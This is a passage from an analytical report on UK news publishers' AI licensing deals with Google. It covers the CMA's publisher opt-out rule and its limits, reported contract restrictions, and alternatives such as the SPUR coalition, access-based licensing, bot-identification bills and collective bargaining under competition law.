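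North gave a more commercial explanation. According to Abu-Fadel, he argued that Reach's live reporting and archives remain valuable as AI companies try to make their products stand out. In March he described Reach's approach to those companies as a mixture of "courtship and courts", so he doesn't seem to have ruled out suing some of them while selling to others.

Executives announcing a deal are unlikely to say they signed it reluctantly, so these statements are weak evidence of what they privately think. Ponsford's unnamed publishers had less reason to be polite. One said that Google was at least talking to publishers and trying to establish a legal basis for using their work, while other AI companies took it without permission.

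A contract gives a publisher a customer it can identify, a record of what it has permitted and somebody to complain to if Google goes beyond that. It may also help publishers show a court that a market for licences exists. But Google's public wording is vague. If it pays for "enhanced content rights" without accepting that AI training needs permission, publishers get a much less useful precedent.

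Publishers also have fewer alternatives than it appears. Ponsford notes that OpenAI typically signs one major publisher in each country and that Anthropic has signed none. The Reuters Institute adds that Amazon and Microsoft are trying out marketplaces. For a mid-sized British publisher that OpenAI hasn't chosen, Google may be one of very few large AI companies offering money.

The Reuters Institute's *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers* lists the usual attractions of AI deals as immediate cash, a promise of more control over how AI companies use and present the journalism, and the hope of adopting AI ahead of competitors. It calls that last advantage doubtful, and warns that a deal that suits both parties may not suit either industry. But a newspaper company's directors are responsible for their own company rather than the whole industry. They have to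 pay their reporters this year, and they can reasonably refuse to risk those jobs on a boycott that other publishers might abandon.

Publishers that sign individual deals might not be abandoning collective efforts. Eugene Huang, a former Google employee who advises the AI company ProRata, told a Press Gazette conference that doing both was "probably a smart move". ProRata sells its own AI service to publishers, so Huang has an interest in their working with AI companies. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years helping to manage Google's publisher partnerships, is much more critical of the deals and thinks they are bad for the news industry in the long term, so his agreement on this point is harder to dismiss. He told Ponsford that individual and collective deals were "not mutually exclusive". The Guardian and the Financial Times have signed deals and also belong to SPUR.

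The right to leave at 90 days' notice strengthens the pragmatic case. A publisher can take the fee, watch its traffic and leave if a better collective offer appears. But with the invented figures, a publisher's income would fall from £4m to £2m if it left while its rival stayed, so it would want to know that others were giving notice at the same time.

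## Do the deals cancel the UK right to opt out?

Since 3 December 2026, Google has had a legal duty to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products while staying in ordinary search. The deals don't remove that duty, but a publisher that has signed one may have promised not to opt out, and the CMA appears to let Google pay for such a promise. It is less clear how much Google can pressure publishers that want to keep their right to opt out.

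### What Google has to offer

The duty comes from the publisher conduct requirement, which the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026. The CMA can set rules of conduct for companies it has designated as having "strategic market status", and it designated Google in general search in October 2025. The CMA's notice defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule protects a recipe blogger as well as a national newspaper.

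Google must give publishers effective controls over training and grounding, inside and outside search. In its accompanying interpretative notes, the CMA says it expects Google to widen its existing opt-out, Google-Extended, to also keep pages out of training for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A separate control covers grounding in search.

| Use of an article | AI features in search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode | AI services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant |
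|---|---|---|
| Training, including fine-tuning | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Grounding | New search control | Google-Extended |

Google therefore doesn't have to let a newspaper refuse training while still appearing in Gemini's answers, or leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, warned that publishers might feel they had to be in AI Overviews because the summaries are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA agreed that separate controls could work, but thought they would be more burdensome and might make the choice too complicated.

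The search control has to work for whole directories of a site and for single pages. The local newspaper with the swimming pool story could keep its whole investigations directory, or only that story, out of AI answers and leave its guides to local walks in.

Google objected that page-level control would require it to crawl sites constantly, burdening both itself and publishers. The CMA had seen no evidence of this, and noted that Google already offers similar settings for other purposes. The CMA also thought more publishers would use the controls if they could hold back some pages without withdrawing everything.

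Google must not get around an opt-out by acquiring the same pages elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI search features, how many people click, and the click-through rate. These figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google has to label the resulting visits so that publishers can check in their own data whether those visitors stay or subscribe.

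The attribution duty is looser. Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and give readers a way to reach the original, but it can weigh this against design and user experience. Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media Group, doubts that credit will make up for lost clicks. He argued in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that a link buried in or below a 500-word AI answer is worth far less than one attached to a short search snippet.

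Paragraph 9 of the CMA's notice forbids Google to "seek to prevent publishers from, or penalise them for, using the controls". The main example is downranking a publisher that opts out. The CMA adds in its notes that a publisher should not lose its snippets by opting out.

This makes refusing much less expensive, so a threat to withdraw is more believable. The invented site earns £5.8 million a year from Google search with Overviews in place. If leaving the AI features also meant losing its snippets, and with them 45% of its search traffic, the site would lose about £2.6 million a year. Under the new rule, it should lose only the visits that come through the AI features, worth £0.5 million to £1.2 million on the earlier estimate.

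However, the protection against downranking applies only if Google changed the ranking to punish a publisher for opting out, and the CMA accepts that opt-outs may have some second-order effects on ranking. A publisher that drops from second to sixth place after opting out will find it hard to show why.

### Where the rule stops

The controls, data and attribution duties apply only to AI output shown to people in the UK, which Google can judge from their devices' reported location. Someone in the US could still get an AI Overview based on pages that a British newspaper had withheld. That matters to The Guardian, which gets 38% of its revenue from overseas, according to figures the CMA cites. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that Google plans to offer its search control worldwide after testing it in the UK. That would help, but the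 CMA's rule does not require it.

The ban on retaliation has no such geographical limit. The CMA added it because publishers might fear that Google would respond to a UK opt-out by downranking them in other countries.

Some of the duties apply only to search. Google doesn't have to provide engagement data for the Gemini assistant or credit publishers there. It also doesn't have to remove articles from models it has already trained.

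Google may also use withheld articles found in open-source datasets, as long as whoever compiled the dataset obtained them legally. The Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and DMG Media were among the objectors, and several publishers pointed out that the legality of some datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use these datasets. So Google could still use the swimming pool story in a model after the newspaper had opted out.

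Another gap in the rule is especially relevant to the deals. The rule covers pages that Google's search crawler collects, but articles that a publisher sends to Google directly under a contract, for example through an API, appear to fall outside it. If so, the contract alone governs what Google can do with those copies, even if the publisher can still use all the controls for its website.

The rule also sets no payment. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair payment terms, but the CMA decided to see first whether the controls helped publishers negotiate.

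*New working paper* (2026), from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, introduces a study in which the competition lawyer Magali Eben asks whether competition authorities are trying to reshape this bargaining without fully accounting for who holds which rights under copyright. This is a practical problem for a publisher considering a Google contract. The CMA has given the publisher a way to withhold its articles, but hasn't decided whether Google would need a copyright licence to use them anyway. If the contract sets a single fee for a copyright licence and the publisher's agreement not to withhold its articles, the publisher can't tell how much Google is paying for each.

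### Contracts signed before the duty began

All three UK publishers known to have signed did so before Google had to offer the controls. The Guardian was in the pilot by December 2025, before the CMA proposed the rule on 28 January 2026. The Financial Times announced its deal two weeks after the proposal. Reach announced its own on 13 October, four months after the rule was made but seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

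At the conference where the Financial Times made its announcement, Google's Sulina Connal said that an opt-out from AI Overviews that did not affect ordinary search would be a "huge engineering project", Tobitt reported. Google started testing such an opt-out, a setting in Search Console, less than four months later, on the day the CMA imposed the rule. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* reported in July that Google was rolling it out to selected website owners, and that it covered AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover.

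A publisher weighing Google's offer in the summer therefore knew that the right to opt out was coming, and might have been able to try an early version. But it couldn't yet insist on that right, and it lacked the figures to judge what the right was worth. In June Google was reporting how often pages appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked on them. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters Digital, told Digiday that with enough data his company could decide very quickly whether to opt out.

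In the autumn, some publishers, including the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews, were still waiting for click figures before testing the opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had until 3 December to report clicks from AI Overviews for users in the UK (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*), so a publisher that signed a deal in August or October had to guess how many visits it would lose by opting out.

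Page-level control comes even later, because the CMA gave Google until 3 March 2027 to build it. This may be the most useful part of the rule for a newspaper with a few exclusive stories and a lot of general news. By withholding only its exclusives, the newspaper would protect the articles that Google can't easily replace and lose little traffic.

The unnamed publisher that told Ponsford about its offer said it could leave the deal with 90 days' notice. If other signatories can do the same, one that gave notice on 3 December could leave on 3 March, the day page-level control becomes compulsory. Without an early exit, a two-year contract signed in October 2026 would last until October 2028. The rule is due to end on 10 October 2030, so the contract would cover nearly half the time the rule is in force.

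By 5 December no major UK publisher had announced that it was using the search control. The duty was two days old, so this is weak evidence of how many will eventually do so.

### The reported threat

Press Gazette has published two versions of the claim that Google's deals restrict opting out. A subheading on Tobitt's July article says that publishers with the new deals can't opt out of "AI indexing". The article says that Google has "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews. A contract could include either term without the other, because the first restricts publishers that have signed and the second is a condition for getting or keeping a deal.

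The evidence for both is thin. Tobitt was repeating another outlet's report of the threat and linked to a New York Post story. PYMNTS's summary of the June report in The Information covers training rights and the loss of Showcase fees but does not mention opting out. Nobody has published a contract with such a clause, and no named publisher has described one.

The claim is still plausible, because the contracts reportedly include grounding and AI Mode. Google's search control switches off AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so a publisher that used it would be withdrawing something Google had just paid for. Most buyers would want a promise that the publisher wouldn't do this. Google would have less justification for requiring that promise if a contract covered only the article overviews and audio briefings in Google News, because it would be using a fee for one product to secure articles for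 another.

The older contracts may differ from the ones Google offered in the summer. The Guardian signed before the CMA had proposed the controls, so its contract is less likely to mention them. A broad licence for grounding could still, in effect, prevent a publisher from opting out if doing so would break its promise to supply its articles.

If a publisher promised not to opt out and then opted out anyway, Google would presumably still have to respect the choice for the pages it crawls, because the CMA's rule has no exception for publishers with contracts. But Google could treat the opt-out as a breach of contract and stop paying the publisher.

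### Can Google pay publishers to stay in?

The first argument against Google is that a clause forbidding a publisher to opt out breaches paragraph 9. Such a clause looks very much like an attempt to "prevent" the publisher from using the controls. The legal power behind the rule seems to support this reading. The CMA imposed paragraphs 3 to 5 and 9 under a section of the Act that lets it stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside ordinary search. An annual fee that a publisher gets only if it stays in AI Overviews is an incentive to stay.

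But that section only describes the kind of rule the CMA is allowed to make. Google's obligations are in the numbered paragraphs of the notice, and none of them mentions incentives. A publisher could argue that paragraph 9 should be read broadly in light of the power under which it was made, but that argument would be harder to make than one based on an outright ban.

It would also fit poorly with the CMA's aim of improving publishers' position "to negotiate deals with Google". A publisher can't sell reliable access to its articles unless it can promise not to withdraw them, because otherwise it could take the money and then opt out. When the CMA assessed the rule's downsides, it didn't expect opt-outs to damage Google's AI models much, partly because Google could pay for content that publishers withheld.

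The CMA's interpretative notes strongly suggest that Google can pay a publisher not to opt out. According to the notes, Google does not breach paragraph 9 if it promotes the benefits of its AI features to publishers, or if it "negotiates an agreement" with a publisher about that publisher's use of the controls. It's hard to see what such an agreement could involve if these payments were banned. So a deal is probably lawful under this rule if Google offers a fee and the publisher can refuse without losing anything it already has.

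It is probably also lawful for Google to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opt out, at least if the pilot pays for the uses they have withheld. Google would not be punishing them by declining to pay for something it isn't getting.

The link with Showcase is a bigger problem for Google. According to PYMNTS, publishers that stay out of the pilot will eventually lose their Showcase fee, and according to Tobitt, publishers that opt out of AI Overviews can't join the pilot. If both reports are right, opting out of AI Overviews would eventually cost a publisher its Showcase fee as well, even though Google pays that fee for something else.

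Suppose a newspaper gets £1 million a year from Showcase, and Google offers to replace this with a £3 million AI contract if the newspaper doesn't opt out. If the newspaper opts out and keeps its Showcase fee, it misses out on an extra £2 million, which looks like an ordinary bargain. If Google then ends the Showcase fee, the newspaper is £1 million worse off than before, which looks much more like a penalty.

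Google could answer that the loss of Showcase wasn't a punishment for opting out, because it was ending Showcase for every publisher outside the pilot, including those that had never used the controls. It could also cite the end of paragraph 9, which refers to disadvantages "in general search", since a fee for articles in Google News is arguably something else. But those words follow "for example", so they more naturally read as illustrating the ban than limiting it. The CMA's notes don't cover Showcase, and this part of the question is open.

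The notes also protect these agreements only against paragraph 9. Paragraph 3 separately requires the controls to be effective, and the CMA expects Google not to do anything that would "frustrate" their effectiveness. A contract with one newspaper would hardly do that, but the same take-it-or-leave-it contract might if Google sent it to every large UK publisher and most of them signed.

The publishers that refused would then gain little from their right to opt out, because Google could write its answers from the articles of competitors that had signed. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* records that a participant raised a similar problem before the rule was final. The summary gives no figure for how many publishers Google can sign before their contracts make the controls ineffective for everyone else.

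The notes record how the CMA interprets its rule, and the CMA can update even the clearest parts while the rule is in force. Google can also take a different approach if it can show the CMA that this approach complies with the rule.

### Would publishers opt out if they could?

A publisher gives up little by promising not to opt out if it would never have done so anyway. At Press Gazette's AI summit on 30 June, several speakers argued that publishers should at least try opting out. Eugene Huang, the former Google employee who now advises ProRata, said it would be a "travesty" if nobody did, because the CMA would be watching how the industry used its new right. He added that publishers that waited 18 or 36 months might by then depend too heavily on their remaining Google traffic to risk an experiment.

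Owen Meredith, who handles public policy at the Daily Mail, agreed that publishers should be looking to use the right. He linked it to a second rule that the CMA imposed on Google in June, which requires fair ranking of search results. He thinks a publisher's article should appear above the AI Overview when it is the most relevant result. If he is right, opting out would be much less risky, because readers would see the article before a summary written from other sites. But Tobitt describes the ranking rule as requiring "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", and it isn't obvious that such criteria determine where Google puts the summary.

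Both men had a commercial interest in the issue. ProRata sponsored the panel and sells a competing AI service, and the Daily Mail was one of its early investors. Josh Muncke of The Economist was more cautious and treated the ruling as another way to test what worked for the magazine's readers.

The main worry about opting out is lost visibility. InternetUA reported in June that a site that uses the control gets no impressions or visits from Google's AI search features. Thomas Lue Lytzen, of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, told Digiday that many publishers might stay in because "they fear the unknown". Dicker feared that Google might eventually tie the rest of Discover to the same control. Many publishers now get so much traffic from Discover that they couldn't realistically opt out if that happened.

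Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, doubted that anyone would use the switch. He said it only controlled where AI answers appeared, but publishers wanted to stop Google from training on their articles and retrieving them for answers (grounding). His criticism applies more to Google's June test, as he saw it, than to the CMA's rule, which requires controls over both uses. According to Digiday, Google says the new control also affects grounding.

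Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, objected to including publishers by default. He argued that if publishers had to opt in, Google would need to persuade them that AI search was good for their business. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's work on digital markets, thought this debate was overblown and said that Google could in principle comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out system. The wording of the requirement allows both, but Google has little reason to choose opt-in, which would give it fewer articles.

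Cohen and Davies reject opt-outs as a solution in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026). In a submission that the CMA summarises, they argued that a right to refuse does little for publishers with much less bargaining power than Google, and preferred compulsory licensing.

The choice is easier for some publishers than for others. Digiday expected subscription-based and niche titles to be the most likely to experiment, because sites that rely on advertising need visits for their revenue. Some large publishers had already blocked Google-Extended by June, but that was much less risky because it kept their articles out of Gemini while leaving them in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

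### The CMA's option on payment

On 13 July Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She said the rule would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate with Google, and that if it didn't secure "a fair exchange of value", the CMA was ready to take further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed". Her letter is more specific than the CMA's June decision, which referred to further measures in general terms, but it doesn't promise to make Google pay.

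The CMA had earlier planned to wait 12 months after imposing the rule, until June 2027, before deciding whether to do more. Its decision and Cardell's letter both allow it to act sooner.

It may not have much evidence by then. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027. In it, Google must state how many publishers are using each control, or give similar data, and explain what it has done to make sure it doesn't prevent or penalise opt-outs. The report would be a natural place for Google to address the reported threat, but it covers the period up to 3 December, so it will include just one day on which the duty applied. The next report is due on 3 July 2027, a month after the 12 months are up. The CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary of each report.

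Forrest fears that Google will present a low number of opt-outs as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. The usage data alone wouldn't show whether publishers stayed in because they were happy with it, because they were afraid of losing traffic, or because they had signed a contract that stopped them from leaving.

The CMA also plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers, because they could show that Google has more reason to pay than before. More deals would be weak evidence of this, since publishers might be signing either because they have more bargaining power or because they fear losing Showcase. To tell which, the CMA would need to know what Google pays, whether the fee rose after June, and what happens to publishers that refuse. It has formal powers to gather information from Google and other companies, so it could ask for the contracts.

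## What could publishers do instead?

Publishers that turn Google down still want AI companies to pay for using their articles, or at least a way to stop them taking the articles for free. British publishers are pursuing common standards, joint licensing, court claims and new laws, often several at once. Most of these efforts began in 2026, and none is known to have made Google pay a British publisher for AI uses.

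### Agreeing how to count

The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. According to a summary by Newsworks, a marketing body for British newspapers, the founders' open letter called for shared technical standards and licensing frameworks, and said publishers should keep practical control of their content and receive "fair value" for it. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review, who is a non-executive director of The Guardian's parent company, noted that titles as politically opposed as The Guardian and The Telegraph rarely work together.

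SPUR started by trying to measure how AI companies use publishers' articles. A newspaper's own software records visits to its site, but when an AI assistant uses an article to answer a question, usually only the AI company knows. In *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*, Tobitt (2026) reported in June that the coalition had proposed a standard way for AI companies to report this use and had asked for feedback. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* describes the aim as a system in which every use is "tracked, priced and paid for".

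Suppose three AI companies use the local newspaper's story about the swimming pool. One reports how often its software fetched the page, another how many answers cited it, and the third how many people saw the link. The newspaper can't add these figures or tell from them which company uses its work most. With a common standard, all three might report the number of answers that cited the story. If one company reported 4,000 answers and had agreed to pay 1p for each, it would owe £40. The standard would provide the count, but the newspaper would still have to negotiate the price per answer.

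Publishers have joined the SPUR Coalition quickly. In June it announced 30 new members at a news industry congress in Marseille, bringing it to 36 publishers and affiliates. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, told the same congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" towards AI companies, according to the text of his speech (Sulzberger, in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*). His newspaper joined in October with more than 40 others, including The Atlantic, The Economist, ITV News and The Observer (Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Press Gazette, the outlet that has reported most about Google's UK contracts, joined too, as an associate member, so it now belongs to a group with an interest in the subject.

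SPUR can't stop Google from signing its members one at a time. The Reuters Institute explains that SPUR is not a collective licensing body and leaves its members free to make their own deals. Members don't promise to refuse a bad offer, so SPUR has no equivalent of Nato's mutual defence commitment, though a subheading in Tobitt's (2026) report on the June sign-ups, *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, describes it as a "Nato for news". The Guardian and the Financial Times have contracts with Google, as does Mediahuis, the Belgian group that became a founding member after the launch and whose €40 million agreement came to light in November.

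Those contracts could still help the coalition, because a publisher can ask for standard usage reports when it negotiates a renewal. But an AI company has little reason to agree, because detailed reports would give publishers evidence for a higher price. Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google partnerships manager, told Ponsford he was sceptical that SPUR could persuade AI companies to share usage data, though he thought the scheme had good potential.

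### Selling access

Chinnappa's proposal is meant to avoid the need to ask for the data. He thinks publishers should jointly block AI crawlers and then sell articles through a shared API for a subscription fee. He said the industry "needs to base its model around access, and not copyright".

Under an access model, an AI company can't get an article until it pays, whereas under a copyright model the publisher has to find out that the company has copied its work and then try to establish that the company needed permission. If an AI assistant needs the swimming pool story, its software sends a request to the publishers' API with a key that identifies the company. The API checks that the subscription covers the story, sends the text and records who asked for it and when. These records give the publishers their own usage figures, so they don't have to rely on AI companies to supply them.

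Those figures would be incomplete. An AI company might download the story once, keep a copy and use it in 4,000 answers, but the API would record one request. Publishers could forbid stored copies in the contract, but they would depend on the company to comply. The model also suits grounding better than training. A company that answers questions about the news has to come back every day, while one that wants an archive for training could subscribe for a month, download everything and cancel, unless the contract limited what it could take.

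Chinnappa believes publishers can sell access jointly while also holding individual deals. That is plausible for a publisher that has sold to one AI company and wants to reach the others, but less clear when the customer is Google. If Google already gets The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reach through separate contracts, a joint subscription offers it fewer articles it doesn't already have. But selling access fits Google's stated position better than a copyright claim does, since Google told the House of Lords that it pays for access.

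The RSL (Really Simple Licensing) Collective, which launched in September 2025, is attempting something similar on a global scale. A website adds a machine-readable file that states what visiting bots may do and on what terms. It can also join the collective, which plans to offer AI companies all its members' content for a single price. Members could withdraw particular articles, or stay out of a licence with a particular AI company, without negotiating each agreement themselves.

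According to the Reuters Institute, RSL Collective had about 1,500 media members, including The Guardian, the Associated Press and People Inc, but its licence was not yet active. The file only lists the rules for bots, so a publisher needs separate technology to block a bot that ignores them.

The AI company ProRata sells publishers a search box that sits on their own pages and answers questions only from licensed articles. It already pays half of any revenue from an answer to the publishers whose work the answer used, in proportion to how much each contributed. If an answer earned 10p in advertising and the swimming pool story supplied 60% of it, the newspaper would get 3p. The box runs on more than 150 titles, but its audience is tiny next to Google's, so for now it can only supplement what a publisher earns from search.

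All these schemes depend on AI companies being unable to get the same articles for less elsewhere. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, reported that some scrapers pretend to be human readers, while others falsely label themselves, for example as a Google bot. Fastly, a cloud network company, found that bots made up 49% of website traffic and that 99% of this bot traffic was unwanted or unverifiable, though a bot that a website can't verify isn't necessarily stealing anything. The media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein, citing data from the company Mordor, put the trade of third-party scrapers and brokers at $1 billion. If that is even roughly right, AI companies can buy copies of articles from many other sources.

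### Why Google is harder to block

Unlike blocking OpenAI, blocking Googlebot removes a publisher from Google search, because the same crawler collects pages for both search and AI. The invented advertising site, for instance, would lose all of the £5.8 million a year it earns from Google search.

Many publishers asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers, one for ordinary search and one for AI. Publishers including the BBC, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said improved opt-out controls would be less effective. With two crawlers, a publisher could see in its own records how often Google visited for each purpose, and could block the AI crawler directly instead of asking Google to respect a setting. Some also thought separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and marketplaces that sell bots access to content. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft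 and OpenAI already run separate crawlers.

Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would impose costs and disrupt search without any tangible benefit to consumers. Microsoft and Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, also thought it disproportionate.

The CMA decided that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, and chose controls because they would probably cost much less. It argued that separate crawlers would still leave a need to trust and monitor Google, because Google would hold a copy of every page its search crawler had collected and could pass those pages to its AI systems internally. The CMA also thought publishers could manage without the extra crawling data, since its rule gives them other figures.

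The argument about the cost of a second crawler was closer. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said it would not materially increase the load on their servers. The CMA replied that a small cost for each publisher adds up across all the sites in Google's index. Several respondents doubted Google's cost estimates because it already runs more than one crawler, but the CMA noted that the others are far smaller. In May 2025 Googlebot made up about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler 3.3%, and its remaining crawlers 4.3%. The CMA considered Google's estimates useful evidence of the rough scale of the cost, alongside its own evidence.

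A separate AI crawler would have given publishers something to sell, although the CMA is right that it wouldn't stop Google from misusing pages collected by the first crawler. A publisher can block an AI crawler and offer to unblock it for a fee, as Chinnappa proposes. With the controls, Google collects the page anyway, and the publisher can offer only its consent to a further use. That consent has had legal weight in the UK since 3 December, so the difference may be modest there, but it is larger abroad, where the CMA's rule doesn't stop Google from using the pages in AI answers. The CMA has to keep the rule's effectiveness under review, so its decision may not be permanent.

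### Sending Google a bill

Some smaller publishers are trying to use contracts instead to separate search from AI. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 UK websites had added "Search-Only Contracts", backed by the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, to their terms and conditions. The contracts let bots copy pages for search but forbid AI companies to copy and reuse them, and set a charge, typically £500 an article, for breaking that rule.

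The campaigners want enforcement to be cheap. Under their plan, a publisher questions a chatbot until its answers show that the model has used an article, then sends the AI company an invoice. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher can start a county court claim online for about £50 and argue the case without a lawyer. If it wins and still gets no money, it can send bailiffs to the company's UK offices. The small claims limit in England and Wales is £10,000, so one claim could cover 20 articles at £500 each.

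This route avoids the unsettled question of whether AI training breaches copyright, but it raises others. A judge would have to accept that a company agrees to a website's terms when its bot loads a page, even if no person has read them. English courts also refuse to enforce a charge that is really a penalty out of proportion to the harm, and Google would surely argue that £500 for a short news story is one. Proof may also be harder than the campaigners suggest. If a resident learns from Gemini that the pool is closing in March, the information may have come from the council's website. A quotation that appeared only in the newspaper would be much better evidence.

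In June the invoices and claims were still a plan. A win would embarrass Google, but county court judgments don't bind other courts, so the next publisher would have to argue its own case from scratch. A publisher that has accepted Google's reported no-sue clause may not be able to bring such a claim.

Platforms can write terms too. In October Meta's new commercial terms for businesses included a clause on scraping, which the News Media Association, the trade body for British newspapers, called a "shameless landgrab attempt" on publishers' websites. By 2 November the CMA had opened an investigation into the terms, according to headlines in InPublishing's *Industry regulation*. A publisher that relies on a platform for readers has the weaker position in a dispute over whose terms apply.

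Larger publishers can bring full lawsuits, but these take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the case had not reached trial by October 2026. In that time, a publisher could complete one of Google's two-year contracts and be negotiating the next. Kint has warned of legal costs in the hundreds of millions, which would rule out a lawsuit for almost any publisher acting alone.

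A publisher can sue one AI company and sell its work to another. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, and sells its articles to Amazon. OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, according to Tobitt. The threat of a lawsuit might encourage OpenAI to pay, or OpenAI might just pay the publishers whose articles it most wants and leave the others to sue.

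### A law against anonymous bots

In March 2026 the UK government dropped a proposal that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The News Media Association (2026) welcomed the decision. Owen Meredith, then its chief executive, urged AI companies to seek licences and ministers to also rule out exceptions for "science and research" or "commercial research". The decision kept publishers' legal position from getting weaker but didn't give them a new right to payment.

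The industry has since concentrated on making bots identify themselves. In June the Conservative MP Damian Hinds introduced the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which he had worked on with the News Media Association. It would require operators of bots that visit UK websites to declare who they are, how to contact them and why they want the content, such as for search or AI training. The long title on UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) page refers to registering operators and placing duties on them, but not to payment. Hinds argues that many website owners now feel pushed to block all bots, and that his bill would make openness "the best route to access".

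The heads of eight national newspapers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill in October (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). They told him that "unidentifiable bots are taking valuable content" and weakening the market for trusted information. Those who signed included the chief executives of the Financial Times and of The Guardian's parent company, and the editors of the Daily Express and the Daily Record, which belong to Reach. People from all three British groups known to have joined Google's News AI pilot therefore signed the letter, and Reach had announced its Google deal only three days before Tobitt's report. The letter is good evidence that publishers with a Google contract will still campaign for tougher rules on AI companies, at least when the rules are not aimed mainly at Google.

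Googlebot already identifies itself, and publishers already know that Google uses the pages it collects for both search and AI. They would therefore learn nothing new from the declaration the bill requires, unless the final law also made operators use a different bot for each purpose. The bill would do more about scrapers that disguise themselves. That could still help publishers indirectly when they deal with Google, because articles become worth more when fewer people can take them without paying. The bill would also make it easier to discover whether Google was paying someone else for pages that a publisher had withheld, which the CMA's rule forbids Google to do knowingly.

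Most bills from backbench MPs fail, and Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, described government support as central to this one's progress in *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*. Hinds has a place in the annual ballot that gives some of these bills priority in the Commons. The second reading, the first full debate, was due on 16 October. Five days later, InPublishing said Parliament had scheduled the debate but gave no result. Burnham could also introduce a similar bill. Even if either bill became law, an anonymous scraper based overseas might ignore it.

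American legislators are trying much the same thing. In June New York's legislature passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which then needed the governor's signature. It would let a news organisation ask for a subpoena to make a service provider identify whoever was behind a harmful bot, and then seek an injunction and damages. That would help with the first difficulty in suing an anonymous scraper, finding out who runs it. In November a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, and 131 organisations wrote in support (Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*).

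### Bargaining as one seller

Denmark's publishers have gone furthest in negotiating together. Their collective, the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation, dates from 2021 and includes the public broadcaster. It began by licensing articles to search engines, social media and news apps, and extended its work to generative AI after ChatGPT launched. It has interim agreements with Google and similar ones with Microsoft's Bing and three smaller search engines.

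Acting together has also had a drawback for the organisation's members. No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, while large publishers in countries such as France, Germany and Spain do. Karen Rønde, who runs the organisation, told the Reuters Institute that her group would rather sign commercial deals than sue, but that many technology companies declined to take part in voluntary mediation or arbitration. In February 2026 the group announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. It alleges that OpenAI trained its models on Danish journalism until at least summer 2024, and gave publishers no way to opt out until at least summer 2023. A collective can share the legal costs among its members, which gives each publisher less reason to wait for another to sue.

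British publishers couldn't simply meet and agree a price. The Competition Act 1998 bans agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and the CMA, which enforces it, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act exempts agreements that bring enough benefits, as long as consumers get a fair share, the restrictions are necessary and plenty of competition remains. It has no general exemption for small sellers facing a powerful buyer. The table is a rough guide to how these rules apply to publishers, but the details of an agreement could change that.

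| What publishers do together | Likely position under UK competition law |
|---|---|
| Lobby ministers or complain to the CMA | Allowed |
| Write a technical standard that anyone may use and nobody has to | Usually allowed |
| License articles through a joint body while staying free to sell alone | Possible, depending on the body's terms |
| Tell each other what Google has offered and how they will respond | Risky |
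| Agree to refuse Google's offer, or to take no less than a set fee | Very risky |

SPUR's design makes more sense in this light, because a coalition that standardises usage reports and leaves prices to its members stays near the safer end of the table. A joint refusal might get publishers out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it is at the riskier end, as are some of the conversations that would help them trust one another.

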